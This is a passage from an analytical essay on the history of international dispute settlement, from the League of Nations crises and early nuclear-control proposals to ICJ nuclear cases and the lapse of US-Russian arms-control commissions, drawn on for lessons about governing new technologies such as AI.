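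In December the Council agreed to Japan's own proposal to send a commission of inquiry, which was led by the British peer Lord Lytton. The commission reached Manchuria the following spring, after Japan had created a puppet state there. It published its report in October 1932. The League's Assembly adopted the report by 42 votes to 1 in February 1933, and Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

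The procedure was almost the same in both cases, so its design cannot explain much of the difference. Greece had invaded over a shooting and gave up little by withdrawing. It also had a long coast that the British navy could blockade. Britain, France and Italy had just agreed on the Locarno treaties, which guaranteed Germany's western borders, and they wanted the fighting stopped before it damaged the goodwill between states.

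Japan wanted Manchuria, which was rich in coal and farmland, and it had the strongest navy in the western Pacific. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were best placed to resist it, did not belong to the League. Britain and France were in an economic depression and did not want to fight over Manchuria. The Japanese government also had poor control of its army. In the autumn of 1931 the cabinet repeatedly assured the League's Council that Japanese troops would withdraw, while officers in Manchuria continued to advance.

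The League's faster action in 1925 helped, because Briand's telegram arrived before the Greeks had taken anything they wanted to keep. Lytton's investigators did not arrive until after the conquest. An earlier inquiry might have exposed the staged explosion sooner, but a vote of 42 to 1 did not turn the army back, and embarrassment is unlikely to have done so.

Greece had reason to think that power mattered more than procedure. In 1923, after gunmen murdered an Italian general in Greece, Mussolini bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu. The League left the matter to a conference of ambassadors from the victorious powers, which made Greece pay Italy 50 million lire. Two years later, Greece had to pay again, this time for invading Bulgaria.

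Other cases fit this pattern fairly well. Sweden and Finland accepted the League's decision on the Åland Islands in 1921, although Sweden lost. Poland, however, kept Vilnius, which its troops had seized from Lithuania in 1920. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, about fifty members imposed economic sanctions, the strongest measure the League ever took. But the sanctions excluded oil, and Britain and France kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

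### Too weak, or bound to fail?

The mechanisms might have worked if governments had made them stronger. The Dogger Bank inquiry succeeded even though its rules exempted disputes involving honour, which suggests that the exemption kept out disputes that states could have settled. In July 1914, Austria and Germany rejected proposals to refer the dispute to The Hague, and broke no binding promise by doing so. In 1925 the League Council stopped an invasion within about a week with the backing of the great powers.

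The opposite conclusion is that no such mechanism could have worked, because the governments that mattered wanted something no mediator or court would give them. Berchtold hurried his declaration of war to escape mediation. The officers in Manchuria invented the dispute the League was trying to settle. Hitler took Germany out of the League in 1933, and by 1939 the British foreign secretary could see no way to accommodate him (Section 2). The League's rules were far stronger than those of the Hague conferences, yet they did no better against a determined great power.

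If the League's three-month delay had been in force in 1914, it would have wiped out Germany's advantage unless both armies had stood still, because Russia needs only 42 days to mobilize in the example above and the delay would have lasted about 90. Germany had refused even a narrow form of compulsory arbitration for this reason. The Hague system's weakness therefore came partly from the same military calculation that made war more likely, and better drafting would not have removed it. A state that expects to gain from moving first has good reason to keep any mechanism slow, optional or full of exemptions, and it can do so years before a crisis.

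For Austria in 1914, Japan in 1931 and Germany in 1939, the evidence favours the second view. Only the threat of defeat was likely to stop them, and a court could not make that threat. The first view is stronger for the last days of July 1914, when the Kaiser and the Tsar were both hesitating and neither could stop mobilizing without trusting the other. They lacked an agreed way to halt both armies and inspect them while others negotiated. The Hague convention did not provide one, and under Article 7 a state that accepted mediation could keep mobilizing unless the parties agreed otherwise. A freeze might also have been easier for Germany to accept than arbitration. In the table, Germany keeps all 28 days of its head start if neither side mobilizes, so Münster's objection would not have applied, provided inspectors could have watched the Russian railways.

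## What happened when states tried to settle disputes over nuclear weapons?

Germany could not have accepted a freeze in 1914 without inspectors it trusted. The first attempts to control nuclear weapons, which began a year before anyone had built one, faced the same problem. A few scientists who knew the weapons were being developed tried to open talks between future rivals before the danger was plain to everyone, which is roughly what Bostrom advises.

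### Bohr's case for telling Moscow

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British government told him about the secret American-British bomb project. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, Bohr (1950) published parts of a memorandum he had written for President Roosevelt in July 1944.

He argued that the two allies would have only a temporary lead, and that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh it. Since the weapon would threaten every country, even governments that distrusted each other had a reason to cooperate. He wanted Britain and the United States to consult the Soviet Union while all three were still fighting on the same side, because early talks might create some of the trust that control would require.

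Bohr's plan required openness. In March 1945 he wrote that every major industrial and military enterprise would have to admit international inspectors. A standing committee of experts would follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the controls. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that his 1944 memorandum gave no details about verification, existing weapons or the order of steps. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr wanted very early consultation because he knew openness was out of character for the Soviet state.

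Churchill rebuffed Bohr in May 1944. Roosevelt met Bohr in August and left him thinking he had made an impression. On 19 September Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected the idea of telling the world about the project in order to bring it under international control. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". But Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so the secrecy protected less than they thought. Stalin could learn from the spies that his allies were building a bomb and hiding it from him.

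By June 1945 some of the project's scientists were worried too. Seven of them in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote *The Franck Report* (1945) for the US secretary of war. They expected other countries to catch up with the United States in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck's group also described something very close to Bostrom's safe first strike. A country losing a nuclear arms race might attack because it feared being outnumbered. It could hide bombs in American cities and set them off together, and a larger American stockpile would not make the cities any safer. Without an agreement, the scientists saw no protection except scattering American industry and people.

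In the Franck Report of June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, then offer to renounce it if other nations accepted controls. They argued that a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. They suggested that an international board could ration uranium ore, or let states mine freely and account for every pound. They thought that states wanted an agreement and that only a lack of trust stood in the way. The United States bombed two Japanese cities that August without holding a demonstration first.

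### Who would own the atom

The idea of international control revived quickly after the war. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in December 1945 to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the US State Department asked a committee to prepare a proposal. Its chairmen were Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who did most of the work.

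Their report of March 1946 started from the premise that inspection alone would fail if states kept their own uranium mines and bomb-capable plants. They therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the mines, refine the ore and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. States could still operate power stations, using fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for weapons. (No treatment could really do this, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, but experts then believed it possible.)

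International ownership would also have made violations much easier to judge. When states may run their own enrichment plants, inspectors have to work out what each plant is for. Under this plan only the authority could run one, so any plant run by a state would have been a violation, whatever the state intended. The authority would have spread its plants among countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

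President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee's report and rewrote parts of it, leaving more of the mining and refining to private industry. His largest addition was punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, listed five kinds of violation:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
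- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant that belonged to the authority or held its licence
- interfering wilfully with the authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence

The treaty would fix the penalties in advance, and could hold individuals responsible, as the Nuremberg trials were doing. Baruch did not say who would decide whether a state was guilty, but he wanted to remove the Security Council veto in cases involving atomic weapons, so that no permanent member could block its own punishment. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the delegates. A state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

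Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, put forward a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | States keep them but may not make weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end of a staged handover | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties work | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking force |
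| Punishment | Left open | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | Each state punishes violations under its own law, and the veto remains |

Time reported that delegates who applauded Baruch in public were calling the veto clause "unrealistic" in private. Acheson, columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace thought it pointless. If a great power began building bombs in defiance of the treaty, the only real sanction was war, and the other powers could go to war with or without a Security Council vote. This criticism seems right for the great powers. Removing the veto would have mattered more for a small state that had a great power to protect it. But Baruch had little room to bargain the clause away, because he had told the American public it was essential.

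### Why Moscow refused

The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits while the United States kept its bombs and made more. If Washington then backed out, it would have lost nothing and learned which sites to attack. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan would make it give up both before bargaining began. Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before finding out whether Moscow would let inspectors in.

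Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any order would have worked. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to strike, and Soviet leaders also feared that outsiders could weaken the regime's hold on its people. They didn't expect fair treatment from a neutral authority either, since the United States and its friends had a majority at the UN. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, wrote that the controlling body would probably be American in reality.

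Stalin did not reject inspection outright, at least in public. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control, according to cables from his personal files that the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway does not think this proves that Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. At the end of December 1946 the UN commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

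### Could earlier talks have worked?

Some writers think a different approach would have had a real chance. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, urged Truman to approach Moscow directly instead of working through a large international body, and Acheson supported him. Omnilogy's blog article *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) holds that the two superpowers "might well have reached an agreement" that way, though it offers little evidence about what Stalin would have accepted. In *A World Destroyed* (1975), the historian Martin Sherwin put more weight on Roosevelt's choice in 1944 to keep the bomb as possible leverage over Moscow when Bohr had offered him an alternative.

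Zaidi and Dafoe take the opposite view and call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that each of several causes was enough to produce it. Most American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for many years, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought Soviet industry too backward to catch up. Stalin wanted his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Better diplomacy would not have changed any of this, and Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in remote circumstances, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two countries having equal forces.

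This is convincing for 1946 but less conclusive about Bohr, because he wanted to approach Stalin a year before Hiroshima and before the Soviet crash programme. The quarrel over inspectors would probably have come up anyway. But an approach in 1944 need not have done much harm, since Stalin already knew about the project and Bohr was not asking the Allies to explain how to build the bomb. Even a small chance of success might have justified it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works by scholars who look to this history for guidance on AI. Such scholars mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning.

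Until 1949 the United States had something fairly close to a safe first strike. The Soviet Union could not have answered with nuclear weapons. But its army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and the United States had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947. Several American generals favoured preventive war. The military analyst George Eliot wanted to threaten Moscow with atomic attacks on its nuclear plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell also argued for threatening war.

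Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint to a public tired of fighting, leaders who thought attacking the Soviet Union was contrary to American principles, and confidence in the country's lead. No court or mediator played a part. The confidence was mistaken, and if officials had known how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb, more of them might have wanted to attack.

### Taking nuclear powers to court

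States that later tried to bring nuclear weapons before the ICJ asked for much less than Baruch had. From 1966 France tested bombs in the atmosphere over its Pacific territories, and fallout drifted across the region. Australia and New Zealand sued in May 1973. France had accepted the court's optional clause, but with an exception for activities connected with national defence, so the two countries also relied on the General Act, a 1928 treaty whose members had agreed to take legal disputes to court. France replied that the court plainly had no jurisdiction and refused to take part.

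In June 1973 the judges voted 8 to 6 that, while the case continued, France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. France tested that summer and the next. In January 1974 it withdrew its acceptance of the optional clause and left the General Act too. The case continued because a state cannot cancel its consent once proceedings have begun. Over the following months, French leaders announced that they would move their tests underground. In December the court held by 9 votes to 6 that these public promises were legally binding, so there was nothing left for it to decide.

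Australia and New Zealand had largely got what they wanted, as France held no more atmospheric tests. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed, because France had also faced years of protest and was by then able to test underground. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the court refused because the original case had concerned only atmospheric tests. France has never accepted the optional clause again, even after it stopped testing, so other states have lost a way to sue it over matters unrelated to nuclear weapons.

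The UN General Assembly avoided the need for states' consent by asking the court for an advisory opinion, in which the judges answer a legal question from a UN body. No state has to agree to the court's jurisdiction, but the opinion binds nobody. The Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In July 1996 the judges split 7 to 7, and the president's casting vote decided the matter. The court held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful in war, but that it could not say whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

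That left out the case that matters most for a first strike, since a government that attacks because it expects to be destroyed otherwise will say that its survival is at stake. The judges did agree unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and to conclude those negotiations.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce that duty. In April 2014 it filed claims against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and the other six did not consent, so the court could not hear the claims against them. In October 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three. The judges held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because it had not made its opposition clear enough to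 the three governments beforehand. In the British case the judges again split 8 to 8, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

The Marshall Islands could in principle have stated its complaint more clearly and sued again. But in February 2017 the United Kingdom changed its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. It excluded all disputes connected with nuclear weapons or disarmament, unless the other four permanent members of the Security Council consented and joined the proceedings. None of those four accepts the optional clause, so each would have to consent to the particular case. Pakistan replaced its own declaration a month later and excluded matters of national security, though it may have had other disputes in mind.

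Advance consent therefore let small states bring nuclear powers to court against their will, which is the advantage described in Section 1. But the judges never ruled on whether any of these governments had broken the law, and two of the governments cut back their consent after a single case. A state can consent in calm times and withdraw that consent once it is sued. The Marshall Islands had asked only for negotiations, and a ruling that required a government to give up weapons it considered vital would presumably have met more resistance.

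### A commission with no judge

By then the two superpowers had been using a much weaker body for years. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement on offensive weapons. They created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with complaints under both. It consisted of an American delegation and a Soviet one, each led by a commissioner. It had no neutral member and could not rule against either side.

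In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), two American commissioners explained how the Standing Consultative Commission worked. Either government could raise a complaint or ask about something ambiguous, and each usually told the other in advance what it wanted to discuss. Proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Sidney Graybeal, who had been the American commissioner until 1976, said this privacy let the two sides clear up an odd-looking activity before outsiders concluded that somebody had cheated. Each side gathered its own evidence, mostly by satellite, and the treaties prohibited interfering with the other side's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them.

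By 1979 the United States had raised eight issues. In one case, American intelligence had seen the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system, tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing air-defence equipment in that role. The Americans raised the issue in early 1975. The Soviet delegation denied any violation, but the activity soon stopped. Graybeal cited the case as proof that a government could complain without revealing how it knew. The Soviet Union, for its part, reasonably complained that shelters the US Air Force had put over missile silos during building work hid the silos from satellites. The Air Force later made the shelters smaller.

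In these cases neither side had to admit guilt or obey a foreign judge, which probably explains why both kept taking part. The cases were also fairly easy to settle. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, observe that several of the treaties mostly confirmed what the two countries had planned to do anyway. A violation would have caused political trouble but would seldom have changed the military balance.

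The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was harder to settle. The ABM Treaty required large early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outwards, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States spotted one under construction deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union had put it there mainly for convenience, and it was poorly suited to guiding interceptors. But its location still broke the treaty, and the United States raised it in the commission in 1983.

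The Soviet delegation claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and complained in turn about American radars in Greenland and Britain. The commission was working badly by this time. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration gave it little importance in its first term, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful talks more difficult. In 1987 Moscow let three members of the US Congress visit the site. They largely agreed that the radar could not run a missile defence, but found that its position and direction broke the treaty and doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space.

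Soviet officials gave way in private before their government did. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks reports that a Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, suggested his side recognized the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to limit its beam with baffles and let Americans check, then hinted that Moscow might have to destroy it. The United States insisted on complete dismantling, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989.

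The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted six years, and the commission did not settle it. Podvig and Woolf think the commission helped by giving both sides a shared understanding of the facts. The decisive pressure came from American officials, who had warned that the Senate might not approve a treaty to cut long-range missiles while the radar stood. Gorbachev wanted that treaty. Linking the radar to the treaty worked, although Graybeal had advised governments in 1979 to settle each complaint on its merits and not link it to anything else.

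### The end of New START

Later treaties had similar commissions, and each depended on its treaty.

| Commission | Treaty | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | ABM Treaty and interim agreement, 1972 | The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Special Verification Commission | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of a violation |
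| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START, 1991 | The treaty expired in December 2009 |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START, 2010 | The treaty expired in February 2026 |

The START commission showed how much two willing governments could loosen a rule. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, essentially its existing Topol-M missile with several warheads instead of one. The treaty banned adding warheads to an existing type, and a new type was supposed to look different enough for inspectors to recognize it. The two sides agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24 with a red box on the end of its container. Podvig and Woolf think the missile could have counted as a serious violation, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of extra warheads. The United States chose not to object. The commission avoided a quarrel by giving up much of the rule's purpose, which may have been a good compromise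 while relations were tolerable.

Nothing similar happened with the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States complained to Russia about a new cruise missile in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014, but the treaty's commission did not meet to discuss it until late 2016. The United States named the missile, the 9M729, only in late 2017, and never gave Russia its evidence that the missile had flown too far. Russia denied the charge and made counter-accusations. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not check the claims on site.

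Both sides could at least agree on where the Krasnoyarsk radar was. The range of a missile is much easier to dispute, especially if the accuser keeps its evidence secret to protect its sources. Graybeal thought that Soviet uncertainty about American intelligence helped deter cheating, but such secrecy also makes it hard to prove a violation to the other side. Still, an open exchange of evidence might not have saved the treaty. Podvig and Woolf note that Russia had already expressed reservations about it, and that the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general.

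New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission planned for Cairo in November 2022, when its war in Ukraine had badly damaged relations with Washington. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, although Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no agreement to replace it.

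The United States and Russia now have no commission for complaints about each other's long-range nuclear forces. They also no longer have the right to inspect those forces, and New START no longer bans them from interfering with the satellites they use to watch each other. China, whose arsenal is growing, has never had such a commission with either country.

Some older channels between Washington and Moscow did not depend on New START. Their hotline dates from 1963, and since 1988 each government has run a risk-reduction centre to exchange official notices. Under a 1988 agreement, they notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and a 1972 agreement covers dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. On the day New START expired, the two governments agreed to restore high-level talks between their armed forces. These channels can help prevent a false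 alarm or calm a crisis, but none of them gives inspectors access to a missile base or requires either government to answer a complaint about its nuclear arsenal.

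## Why are strong institutions usually built after wars?

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline less than a year after coming close to war over Cuba. Governments founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after wars that killed millions. To follow Bostrom's advice, governments would have to build something comparable without a disaster or a narrow escape to push them, and there is some reason to doubt that they can.

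Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". His examples include the League of Nations, the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he traces to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons, which he traces to the trenches of the First World War. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, but Chesterman replies that the states and companies with power over AI may have little incentive to do it. Several governments founded AI safety institutes after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. By 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and many who attended that year's summit thought it resembled a trade show.

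Some of Chesterman's examples fit the rule better than others. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. He also points out that states acted swiftly on the ozone layer after scientists found alarming damage, though no catastrophe had occurred. If an alarming discovery counts as a crisis, the rule is much less discouraging for anyone who wants to act early.

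### Why winners accept limits

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) links the building of institutions to great wars, which destroy the old rules and leave one state, or a few, suddenly much stronger than the rest. The winner can dominate the others, abandon them, or use its temporary strength to set up an order that they will accept. The weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so they may agree to rules that favour the winner if the same rules also restrain it.

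Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner of a war and a weaker state divide something worth 1 now and something worth 1 later. The winner can force through a share of 0.80 now, but only 0.50 later, once the weaker state has recovered. Each time, the winner loses 0.10 by coercing and the weaker state loses 0.10 by resisting.

| | Winner: now / later | Winner's total | Weaker state: now / later | Weaker state's total |
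|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner dominates | 0.70 / 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both accept fixed shares | 0.65 / 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.70 |

The winner gives up a little now in return for much more later, and both states gain overall because they stop putting resources into the struggle. But the winner could do slightly better by ignoring the agreement now, and the weaker state by ignoring it later, so each needs some assurance that the other will stick to it. Ikenberry thinks democracies can give this assurance more easily, since foreign governments can see how they make decisions and can lobby the people who make them.

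Ikenberry uses the theory to compare three settlements. Britain was in a leading position after Napoleon's defeat in 1815, but a proposed general guarantee of security failed because the monarchies could not bind themselves. Tsar Alexander I of Russia ran an eccentric and highly personal foreign policy, so other states could put little trust in his promises. In 1919 more of the leading states were democracies. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was possible then, and blames its failure on President Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power, and quarrels among the allies. By 1945 the United States was far more dominant, and European governments badly wanted its commitment. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the UN, the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, NATO, and several alliances in Asia.

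This is a good explanation of why the winners of wars build institutions, but it rests on very few cases. It also explains more about relations between the United States and its friends than about relations between rivals who might fight. Even the Second World War, the worst war in history, did not lead to a court with compulsory jurisdiction over the great powers, because they opposed it. That is the kind of dispute settlement that would matter most for Bostrom's purpose.

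Power can also shift suddenly without a great war, as Ikenberry argues it did at the end of the Cold War. In the following years, states adopted a convention that banned chemical weapons and provided for inspections. They also gave the World Trade Organization a system of binding rulings that members could not avoid by refusing consent. In calmer periods, though, states spend little on coercing each other, so an agreement like the one in the table would save them little.

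### What stands in the way in peacetime

People find it harder to see the need for a treaty in calm times. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many people who had argued for binding arms control during the Cold War changed their minds in the 1990s. They thought voluntary measures and joint projects to reduce the nuclear threat would work faster than treaties, which needed long negotiations and bitter ratification fights. The administration of George W. Bush went further and considered formal arms control dangerous if it hindered weapons the United States might need. Relations between Washington and Moscow were then better than at almost any time since 1945, and the two governments should have used that period to prepare for a worse one.

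Governments also dislike giving up control over how a quarrel ends. Guzman's *The Cost of Credibility* explains why most treaties do not make dispute settlement mandatory. A mandatory clause makes states more likely to comply, but it also increases the harm to the parties from each violation that still happens. Suppose a violation does 10 units of damage, and a clause cuts its likelihood from 20 to 10 per cent. Expected damage falls from 2 to 1. If litigation and its consequences add 8 units to each remaining violation, the expected loss is 1.8 and the clause is worth having. If they add 12, the expected loss is 2.2 and the states are better off without it.

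By this calculation, a dispute-settlement clause should be most attractive where a violation would be catastrophic, provided the clause makes the violation even slightly less likely. But a government that expects to destroy its main rival has little reason to fear a court ruling, so the clause is unlikely to deter it.

Strong states give up more than weak ones when they agree to a court, since a state with a powerful army and a weak legal case does better by bargaining (Section 2). A government that expected its country to decline might still prefer to lock in the rules while it was ahead, as in Ikenberry's theory. But it would have to persuade its public that the decline was coming, and accept a smaller share today for a benefit that a later government would enjoy.

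Legislatures and holdouts add delay. When the United States accepted the ICJ's optional clause in 1946, the Senate insisted that the United States would decide which disputes were domestic and therefore outside the court's jurisdiction. The 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are still missing. If each of the 44 governments had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be about 10 per cent. A treaty can avoid this by starting with the states that are willing, but the states most likely to fight each other may then stay outside.

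Voters may give politicians little reason to build institutions before a war. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, county by county, with federal spending on natural disasters in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control.

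Increasing disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person raised the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent nationally. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The federal government nonetheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness.

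They also found that only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. A court that prevents a war sends nobody a cheque.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that voters are this short-sighted. In its national surveys, a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even when it meant less relief or higher taxes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. The paper suggests that politicians may go unrewarded because the public rarely hears about their prevention work. Both studies could be right, since people can want prevention without noticing who provides it. Dispute settlement would be even harder to notice, because nobody can point to a war that did not happen. But the ICJ costs only about $30 million a year, so leaders who support a stronger court would be asking taxpayers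 for very little.

### Possible only when unimportant?

Hostility between rival governments may be a deeper obstacle to agreement than impatient voters. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". He called this the arms control paradox, and Payne (2020) explains the reasoning in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*. Hostile states most need to limit each other's weapons, but their hostility prevents them from agreeing. Once they are friendly enough to agree, the weapons hardly threaten them. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, also concluded that political relations had driven arms control much more than the reverse.

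The paradox is hard to test, because anyone who believes it can call an agreement unimportant on the grounds that rivals were able to sign it. The ABM Treaty is a difficult case for Gray, because the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals and were both building missile defences when they agreed to limit them in 1972. Gray is more persuasive about agreements that confirmed what both sides already planned to do, which Podvig and Woolf found in several of the nuclear treaties. Bauer replies that arms control also includes softer measures, such as exchanging information, and remains useful partly because its role has changed.

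Bostrom does not discuss Gray, but he could accept Gray's paradox and still recommend building institutions early. If governments can reach an agreement only while it seems unimportant, they should make it then, so that it is in place when relations worsen.

Another advantage of acting early is that governments do not yet know which of them a rule will hurt. Suppose that one of two states will eventually lead in some new weapon, and that a rule would leave the leader worse off by 3 and the other state better off by 5. If each has an even chance of becoming the leader, the expected value of the rule to each is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1, so both have reason to accept it. Once they know who leads, the leader will refuse. The argument therefore applies only while neither state is confident that it will lead. In 1945 many American officials expected to keep the atomic bomb to themselves for years,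 so they did not face this uncertainty.

Building a mechanism early solves the timing problem, but it doesn't give ministers and legislators a motive to act, and they neglect agreements that seem unimportant. A mechanism agreed by friendly governments must also still work after they become hostile, and Gray would expect the hostility to defeat it. Neglect is less of a danger for a dispute-settlement treaty than for a weapons ban, because governments can also use the treaty in ordinary disputes (Section 1).

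### Rules that came before the disaster

Several agreements between states did not follow a great war, or banned a weapon before armies came to rely on it. The dispute clauses in these four differ widely.

| Agreement | Year of agreement | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | They choose any peaceful method. The ICJ can hear the case only if every party to the dispute consents |
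| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | They can ask for consultations about harmful interference. No court or arbitrator has a role |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | 1982 | Either side can usually obtain a binding ruling, but members can exclude military activities and sea boundaries |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1995 | It has no procedure |

Seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. Britain tried to take Argentina and Chile to the ICJ in 1955, but neither accepted the court's jurisdiction. Scientists from twelve countries then worked on the continent during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and their governments wanted the research to continue.

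The Antarctic Treaty left existing territorial claims in place. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim, so no state had to concede. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions. The governments that run it can inspect any station at any time, which makes it unusually strong on fact-finding, though it is weak on access to a judge. Agreement was easier because Antarctica had little military or commercial value at the time. Even so, the treaty froze a dispute that had already led to gunfire and that the ICJ had been unable to hear.

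In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Neither had put one there, although the United States had exploded one in space in 1962. Missiles on land could do the same job more cheaply and accurately, so both sides gave up something they did not much want. Gray might fairly have called this unimportant. But the Outer Space Treaty has no expiry date, so it was still in force decades later, when rockets had become much cheaper. The balloon ban of 1899 expired just as aircraft were improving.

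The law of the sea convention is the closest of the four to what Bostrom wants, because its members accept compulsory rulings in advance. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, and coastal states wanted the fish and oil near their shores. Negotiators combined these and many other issues into a single package that states had to accept or reject as a whole, so each side would have lost something valuable if the talks had failed. Seafaring states also wanted judges to stop coastal states from stretching their new rights. Governments spent nine years negotiating the convention and another twelve bringing it into force, and the United States has still not joined.

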